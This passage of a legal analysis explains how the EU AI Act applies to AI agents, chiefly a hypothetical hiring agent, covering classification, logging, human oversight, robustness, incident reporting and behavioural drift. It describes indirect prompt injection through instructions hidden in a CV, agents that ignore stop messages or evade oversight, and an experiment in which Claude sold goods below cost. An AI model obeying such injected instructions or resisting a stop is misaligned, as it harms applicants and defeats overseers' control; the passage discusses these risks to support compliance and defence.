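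*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. For example, an agent that only orders new tubing for a hospital drug pump probably isn't a safety component, but one that stops the pump when it detects a dangerous dose is.

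The July regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Agents with a sensitive use

Most office agents have nothing to do with regulated products, so Article 6(2) matters more for them. It refers to Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas:

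- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

An agent that works in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the listed uses. Under employment, for example, the list includes evaluating job candidates but not advertising a company as a pleasant place to work.

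Under the European Commission's draft, having a person involved doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if adding a reviewer let a provider avoid that category. Anthropic's test of approval prompts supports this position, since people approved most of the dangerous commands.

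### The exceptions, and how profiling removes them

An agent with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it meets at least one of four conditions:

1. **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates would qualify. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" wouldn't, because that is a judgement about their value.
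2. **It improves the result of finished human work.** It could make a written decision clearer, but it couldn't propose a substantially different one.
3. **It detects patterns in past decisions.** It could point out that a recruiter's decision doesn't fit earlier ones, as long as a person properly reviews the case before anything changes.
4. **It prepares for an assessment.** It could find the rules that a caseworker needs, but it couldn't recommend how to decide the case.

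The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. A provider cannot get a separate exception simply by arguing that the system is low-risk.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. In one of the draft's examples, a system that compares hiring decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies could meet the third condition. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions, so the exception doesn't apply.

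The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into service, and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can check the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Data-protection law still applies to an exempt agent that handles personal data.

### Classifying the hiring agent

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The hypothetical hiring agent does both. However, the examples in the European Commission's draft suggest that several parts of its work would be exempt if they were separate products.

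| Task as a separate product | Draft's classification |
| --- | --- |
| Organising information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Confirming a professional qualification in an official register | Exempt |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt |
| Confirming by email that an application has arrived | Exempt |
| Checking applicants' backgrounds online and giving them risk scores | High-risk |
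| Scoring applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk |

The hiring agent combines tasks of both kinds. Under the draft, which explicitly mentions agentic systems, linked parts are assessed as a whole when they serve one high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk category by having one agent parse CVs, another score applicants and a third book interviews. The safer design, in which a reader with no tools fills in a form and ordinary code calculates the score, is almost certainly high-risk too, because the reader's answers determine the score.

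The draft is less clear about parts that have other uses. One paragraph could mean that any system connected to an agentic system loses its exception. Another lets a genuinely separable function keep it if its output doesn't materially influence decisions about individuals. The second reading makes more sense. Under the first, a company-wide calendar tool could become high-risk because the hiring agent books interviews through it.

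Profiling rules out an exception regardless of other factors. The agent uses personal data to judge how well each applicant would suit the job, which closely fits the definition of profiling. Having a recruiter approve every rejection doesn't exempt the agent either. In the draft's background-check example, a person formally reviews each case, but the system is still high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances.

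The employer could keep an agent outside the high-risk category by limiting it to extracting the dates and qualifications from each CV, letting recruiters search them, and booking interviews with the people the recruiters choose. But the recruiters would then have to assess all 500 applicants themselves. It seems the agent could record that an applicant has 20 months of experience but not compare this with the two years the job requires, because the draft treats systems that assess how well someone's experience fits the selection criteria as high-risk.

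### Classifying a coding agent

Writing software isn't one of the uses in Annex III, so an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, even if it works unsupervised for days and could delete a company's database. Because the category depends on an agent's purpose, it is a poor guide to the damage the agent could do with its tools, which an overseer still needs to assess separately.

A coding agent can become high-risk if its provider adds features for managing programmers. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that rates each programmer's code for an annual appraisal would fall under this point, but one that reviews the same code only to find bugs would not. An agent that assigns the most interesting projects to the programmers it rates as most capable would also be covered.

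The code's purpose can also matter. If a coding agent writes the software that stops the hospital pump, that software may be a safety component. The agent probably isn't one, because it doesn't become part of the pump. An agent that stays in the pump and changes the software while it runs would be harder to rule out as a safety component.

### Classifying a general office assistant

An office assistant that drafts letters, summarises meetings and finds files has no listed use either. But its users can ask it to do almost anything, including ranking job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether this automatically makes tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT high-risk.

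The European Commission's draft makes the provider responsible for limiting what an assistant is for. If the provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude that use if the advertising shows the assistant ranking CVs.

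This is probably the most contestable part of the draft. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the draft comes close to treating a foreseeable use as an intended one. But a company that sells an assistant for all kinds of office work can't easily claim that it never had personnel work in mind. The draft's approach also gives providers a good reason to say clearly which uses they have excluded. If the final version keeps this approach, providers of many general assistants will have to either market them much more carefully or comply fully with the high-risk rules.

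The draft's staff-management examples help show where an assistant's work becomes high-risk. Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire is exempt if the assistant doesn't suggest what to do about it. Allocating desks or lunch breaks usually isn't important enough to count as high-risk. Deciding whether to grant a leave request can be important enough, even if a manager formally makes the decision but relies heavily on the assistant's answer.

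### When a company becomes the provider

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, so a company that only meant to use an agent needs to know whether it has become its provider. Under the current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

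| What the employer does | Provider of the hiring system |
| --- | --- |
| Buys a hiring agent and uses it as sold | The supplier |
| Buys a hiring agent and puts its own brand on it | The employer, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| Builds a hiring agent on another company's model and uses it under its own name | The employer |
| Uses an office assistant to rank applicants when the supplier has clearly excluded hiring | The employer |
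| Uses an office assistant to rank applicants when the supplier advertises it for that | The supplier |

An employer that builds its own agent is both its provider and its deployer, so it has both sets of duties. It doesn't normally become the provider of the underlying model, which remains the model developer's responsibility. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes that a company has become a model provider when it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Training a large model further on a few thousand CVs would take far less than that.

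An employer that repurposes an assistant for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties with little help from the original provider. Normally, the original provider has to give the employer technical documents, information about known failures, and access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer should therefore read the original provider's exclusions before giving an assistant a task like ranking applicants.

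An employer that builds a hiring agent is in a better position because the law requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools and other components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models aren't. Suppliers that don't comply can now face fines.

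The rules leave some common cases unclear, such as whether an employer becomes a provider when one recruiter pastes CVs into the office assistant without permission, or whether replacing an agent's model is a "substantial modification". In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a regulation think tank, noted that the AI Office was still working on guidelines for modifications and for the division of responsibilities. Until those come out, an employer should at least forbid staff to use general assistants for tasks listed in Annex III, and enforce the ban where its software allows.

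### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's July regulation postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that companies have more time to prepare, but the core obligations haven't changed.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
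| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; measures to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring agents |
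| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in Annex I products |

A high-risk system already on the market or in service before its compliance date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the employer starts using the hiring agent in November 2027, the employer could keep using it for a while without meeting those rules. The exemption may not last long, because companies often change their agents' models, instructions and tools. However, the regulation doesn't say which of these changes would count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

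### What already applies to other agents

Coding agents, office assistants and hiring agents already have to comply with the AI Act's bans. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people especially relevant to agents, and says developers may need to build in safeguards against both. The Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

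Since August, transparency duties have applied to agents that deal directly with people. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Tools that help a person who sends the final reply are exempt, as are internal assistants used by trained staff. The hiring agent therefore needs a notice if it answers applicants' questions by itself, but probably not if a recruiter checks and sends each answer.

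Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, though minor editing is exempt. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

All providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use. Since the July regulation, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge. For the recruiter who approves rejections, useful training would cover the kinds of mistake the agent makes and how to refuse a request.

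Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as an office assistant from a large AI company. National regulators still supervise employers that use such an assistant.

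## Meeting the AI Act's duties for a high-risk agent

From 2 December 2027, a company that sells a hiring agent in the EU must meet the Act's high-risk rules. Before selling the agent, the company must check that it meets those rules in a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it complies, add the CE mark used for regulated products and register it. *Article 16* of the Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, lists these tasks. For a hiring agent, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body, so it needs good evidence because others might not examine that evidence until something goes wrong.

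Most of the rules set a goal and leave the method to the provider. The European Union's July regulation hardly changed their wording.

### Managing risks before the sale

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the agent does. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must also update this work with what it learns after the sale. For the invented hiring agent, the risks include wrongful rejections, discrimination and leaked records. Foreseeable misuse includes a recruiter approving every rejection without reading it.

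The Act also ranks the remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Controls address risks that design can't eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Limiting each run's database key to one applicant is therefore better than warning recruiters to look out for leaks.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the agent before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider can't choose the threshold after seeing the results. For example, a provider might allow the agent to wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants, and want 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The test then needs about 300 qualified applicants if the agent wrongly rejects none of them, about 470 if it rejects one and about 630 if it rejects two. The applicants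 should come from many different jobs, since one error can affect many applicants for the same job.

The AI Act doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider decides, and a regulator may disagree later. The Act also has no method for risks that arise only when an agent combines several permitted actions. Good evidence would be a dated list of risks from both single tools and combinations of tools, with the thresholds, test results and reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

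### What the logs have to be able to record

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and the recorded events must be relevant to three purposes. The right-hand column of the table shows what those purposes could mean for the hiring agent.

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Events worth recording |
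| --- | --- |
| Identifying situations that may create a risk or a substantial modification | Changes to the model, instructions, tools or memory; blocked calls; suspected injections |
| Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | Scores, final outcomes, tool errors and recruiters' refusals |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system in use | Tool calls, the facts behind each proposal, approvals and stops |

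Article 12 doesn't list what a hiring agent's logs must contain. It doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, written reasoning, the source of a fact or the name of the person who approved an action, and it doesn't require a tamper-evident log. Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it.

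The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. This gives the provider a lot of freedom, but a log that contains only "email sent" and a time would probably fall short. It wouldn't show that the model had changed, which is one of the situations the log has to help identify.

Article 12 covers what the system must be able to record. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both companies should check the time limits for discrimination claims before they choose a deletion date.

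The Act requires providers to keep only the logs "under their control", which may not include all of an agent's records. If a third company runs the underlying model, it may hold the only record of which version answered a request. The provider should secure access to that record in its written agreement with the supplier. To show compliance, the provider could keep a list of logged events with the purpose of each, a retention schedule, and a few test runs reconstructed from the logs alone.

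### What the provider has to tell the employer

Under Article 13, an employer must be able to interpret the agent's output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the agent's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures, any changes planned in advance, and how to collect and read the logs.

Article 13 doesn't mention tools or permissions, though an agent's risks depend heavily on both. A provider may have tested the agent with a mailbox that could send email only to applicants, while the employer connects one that can send it to anybody. The accuracy and security figures would then describe a different set-up from the one the employer uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between the companies that make models, build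 systems and use them.

The instructions should therefore name each tool, the minimum access it needs and the set-ups that the provider tested. They should also describe known failures in terms a recruiter can use, such as "often miscounts overlapping part-time jobs". To test the instructions, the provider could give them to recruiters who have read nothing else and ask which proposed rejections need a closer look.

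### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build in some oversight measures, and the deployer must carry out others on the provider's instructions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

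| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | A way to do it for the hiring agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Error rates by type of CV, and an alert when the rejection rate jumps |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Planted wrong rejections, with the results shown to the recruiter |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The relevant lines of the CV beside the job requirement |
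| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A refusal button that takes no more effort than approval |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | One control that halts every copy of the agent |

The duties in this list don't require a person to approve every action or understand how the model works internally. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. An employer could therefore review a sample of the agent's invitations and require a person to approve each rejection, if that suits the risks.

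A "safe state" is harder to define for an agent than for a machine that can just be switched off. If a recruiter stops the hiring agent between steps 7 and 8, an applicant may have an interview that nobody has told them about. The harness should hold unsent emails, list the half-finished cases and let a person complete or undo each one. The harness also has to enforce the stop, since an agent can ignore a message telling it to stop. Nannini and colleagues identify evasion of oversight as a compliance problem specific to agents, and link it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

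Article 14 especially targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity among those requirements. Having a human reviewer is therefore a poor justification for weak design elsewhere. The most convincing evidence of effective oversight would be how many planted errors the recruiters caught at their normal workload, and the result of a drill in which somebody stopped the agent halfway through a batch.

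### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 15* page doesn't specify which metric to use for an agent, so the hiring agent's provider could quote its accuracy as 99%, the share of steps that are correct, or 92.3%, the share of runs without an error. An employer would learn more from the share of qualified applicants the agent wrongly rejects.

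Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of whether an agent performs its task, though they think robustness is the best of the three. The Act's robustness rule, Article 15(4), addresses some of the ways agents fail. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. It also requires the provider to control feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If the hiring agent saved its own scores and used them to judge later applicants, an early bias could reinforce itself.

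### Whether Article 15 covers prompt injection

Prompt injection doesn't appear by name in Article 15, but Article 15(5) almost certainly covers the indirect kind. (Nannini and colleagues cite the cybersecurity rule as Article 15(4), but in the Act it is 15(5).) Three parts of it apply to an applicant who hides instructions in a CV:

- The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant has permission to submit a CV but not to change how the agent scores it.
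- Where appropriate, the provider must guard against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".
- Where appropriate, it must also guard against "confidentiality attacks", which would cover an instruction to leak other applicants' records.

Article 15(5) covers prompt injection even though the Act describes such inputs as "adversarial examples or model evasion". Those terms come from research on tricking classifiers, for example with altered images, and obeying a hidden instruction is a somewhat different failure. But the general rule on third parties isn't limited to what those terms cover. Direct injection by the employer's own recruiter is less clear, because a recruiter with access isn't obviously an unauthorised third party. The provider would still have to consider it as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

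The Act requires resilience "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum attack success rate. One successful injection therefore doesn't prove a breach, but it is also hard for a provider to know when it has done enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

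Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist suggests documenting error rates and keeping reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. For an agent, the security tests should include attackers who adapt, and the report should give the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards. The provider should also show what happens when an attack gets through, for example that the run for one applicant can't open another applicant's record.

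Under the July regulation, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider would still have to show that the agent is accurate and robust.

### Monitoring the agent after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 3, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for a hiring agent if applicants use their own agents.

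The text doesn't set a schedule or specify how a provider should get data from an employer that doesn't want to share it. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring agents.

The provider could run the same 200 invented applicants through the agent every month and after every update. A change in the results would show that the agent now behaves differently, although a fixed set can't reveal problems with new kinds of CV. The provider should also compare recruiters' refusals across employers. The evidence needs to include what staff did about the findings, because a chart alone would show only that the provider had collected data.

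### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent is most likely to cause the last kind. Miscounting one applicant's months of experience probably wouldn't qualify by itself, but systematically giving women lower scores for career breaks probably would.

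The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider's deadlines for reporting to the authorities:

| Type of incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| --- | --- |
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, before the 15 days are up. It can send an incomplete report first. The 15 days can start when the employer learns of the incident, so an employer that waits a week to pass on a complaint may use up half of the provider's time.

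Article 73's 15-day deadline could be hard to meet. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach at least 29 days before the company emailed Services Australia. Article 73 didn't apply to that experimental model in Australia, but a provider that took as long to report under it would miss the deadline.

After reporting an incident, the provider has to investigate it. Until it has told the authorities, it can't change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rewriting the agent's instructions, clearing its memory or switching its model could all do that. It is safer to stop the agent and save everything before making repairs. If another company hosts the model, the provider also needs that company to keep the old version available. A rehearsed procedure with named staff would be good evidence that the provider can do this in time.

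The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared that September and describes the reports as an early warning system for regulators.

### When a changing agent has been substantially modified

An agent can change after its conformity assessment when somebody updates it or it saves new notes. Article 3(23), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale or first use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

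The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The resulting changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance and assessed them in the initial conformity assessment. Notes in an agent's memory seem to fit this description even though the model itself doesn't learn anything, but no court has ruled on whether they do.

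| Change to the hiring agent | Is it probably a substantial modification? |
| --- | --- |
| It saves notes about qualifications, within limits that the provider assessed and documented | No |
| It saves notes without such limits, and they start to alter its scores | Yes, if they affect compliance |
| The provider moves to a new model that it hadn't planned for | Yes, if accuracy or security gets worse than the requirements allow |
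| The employer connects a browser that the provider never assessed | Yes, if it weakens the agent's resistance to attack |
| The employer uses the agent to choose staff for promotion | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| Applicants start sending a new style of CV | No, but the provider must monitor the effect on accuracy |

The hardest cases are changes whose effect on compliance is not yet known. Article 3(23) refers to a change that affects compliance, while the recital refers to one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Only the article is binding, but a cautious provider would retest after any change that fits the recital.

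Providers can avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying permitted changes in the initial assessment. For example, they could permit a new model version if it passes a fixed set of tests, and permit notes about qualifications but not about individual applicants. CERRE points out that successive changes can also move a system into another risk category, so a provider of a lower-risk agent needs a similar check.

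### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. The employer must use the agent according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. A job description that mistakenly asks for ten years of experience would clearly fail this requirement.

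The employer must also monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority and any importer or distributor.

Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Before using such a system at the workplace, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, which would matter if staff could apply for the job.

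The text sets no limit on how many cases one overseer can handle. The requirement for "necessary support" is a good argument that time counts too, though a trained recruiter with formal authority but 20 seconds per decision might seem to meet the rule on paper. The employer's evidence could include the recruiter's written authority to refuse, figures on workload and refusals, copies of the notices to applicants and a record of each problem reported to the provider. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns against assuming that compliance is the vendor's job, and says a deployer will have to show how it uses, monitors and logs each system.

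Public employers and some private companies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Article 86 gives an applicant the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer, here the employer, bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

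A useful answer to applicant 212 might be: "The job required two years of nursing experience. Our AI system calculated 20 months from the CV you sent first, and proposed a rejection. A recruiter saw that calculation and approved the rejection. Neither used the corrected CV you sent at 11:05." From this, the applicant can see what the agent and the recruiter did, which facts mattered and what to challenge. The employer should take these facts from the logs, not from the agent's own account.

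Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to a copy of the log, an explanation of the model's internal calculations or a new decision. It also sets no deadline for the employer to respond. The phrase "role of the AI system" doesn't specify how much of an agent's long run the employer has to describe. Describing the steps that affected the result is probably enough, and listing every database query would make the explanation less clear.

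The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a related right when a decision is fully automated. AlgoSoc argues that the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of the older one. That seems too pessimistic for hiring agents with an approval step. A recruiter's genuine involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, but Article 86 still applies if the decision was based on the agent's output.

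According to their pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86* and *Article 73* (which covers incident reports) both apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation left those dates unchanged but postponed the rules that classify a hiring agent as high-risk, so neither article will probably have much effect on hiring agents until December 2027.

### Whether some agents can't comply at all

Nannini and colleagues conclude in their April 2026 paper that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts while in use. If nobody can trace the change, the provider can't tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed.

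The Act's flexible wording weakens this claim only a little. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider doesn't have to explain every difference between two runs. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the system must also perform consistently at that level throughout its life, and a provider that can't detect drift can't show that it does. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) gives the provider little leeway, because it applies to a list of what overseers must be able to do, and the first item is monitoring for unexpected performance.

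The claim is right about drift that is truly untraceable, but it probably applies to fewer agents than it seems to. A provider can fix the model version, keep every version of the memory and repeat the same tests each month. These measures can show that a model's results have changed and which components changed beforehand, but not why the model gives a different answer. A provider would have serious difficulty meeting the Act's duties with an agent that rewrites its own instructions without keeping the old ones, or that runs on a model its supplier replaces without notice.

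In a paper first released in March 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's actions and reverse them in time. The paper opens with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the shop had lost money by the end of the month. The failure was spread across many outputs, so a person checking one sale at a time could easily have missed it.

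The words "appropriate and proportionate" address part of the criticism. They mean that an overseer doesn't need to understand and reverse every step, and monitoring the shop's weekly profit could be better oversight than approving each discount. But they don't exempt an agent from oversight because it is fast or independent. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight without that qualification, and Article 14(3) requires the measures to match the system's autonomy as well as its risks, so more autonomous agents should have stronger measures.

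The provider of the hiring agent can create the review time that Article 14 assumes by holding each rejection until a recruiter has reviewed it. The criticism is much stronger for an agent that must take serious, irreversible actions faster than anyone could review them. Such an agent may be unsuitable for a high-risk use under the current law. Gardhouse and colleagues also have a point about oversight in practice, since most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment approved a dangerous command they were free to refuse.

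### Standards that could settle the details

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system following that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards could settle many of the questions the Act leaves open, such as how to test an agent's accuracy.

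Nannini and colleagues describe the drafts as they stood in January 2026:

| Subject | Draft standard | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | Public enquiry completed |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Working draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12–14) | prEN 18229-1 | Working draft |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-2 | Working draft |
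| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Working draft |

The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to skip a final voting stage for the six most delayed drafts.

Even finished standards may not settle much for agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also note that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity drafts. But they say the risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and they expect the cybersecurity standard to cover privilege limits enforced outside the model. A provider designing an agent now should probably build in such limits without waiting for the final text.

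### Fines and enforcement

Breaching the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, or the deployer's duties in Article 26, can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the July regulation extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million.

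Articles 72, 73 and 86 don't carry this fine, so national law generally sets the penalties for breaching them. But a provider with no monitoring system or procedure for reporting incidents also breaches its duty to have a proper quality management system, and breaching that duty does carry the fine.

National authorities will supervise most hiring agents, but the AI Office will supervise some providers because the same company or group made both the agent and its model. In those cases, incident reports go to the AI Office, which can fine the provider for breaching any applicable part of the Act. The AI Office can also inspect premises, order the provider to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the provider complies with an order.

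The Commission's best-known inquiry into agent incidents falls under rules other than the high-risk duties. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

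These questions concern the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that such companies report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c), separately from Article 73. The inquiry therefore doesn't test the high-risk rules, which don't yet apply to hiring agents. A request for information also isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

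Uuk also reports that civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU in an open letter to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. A regulator has the same difficulty verifying what a hiring agent's provider declares when the provider did its own conformity assessment.
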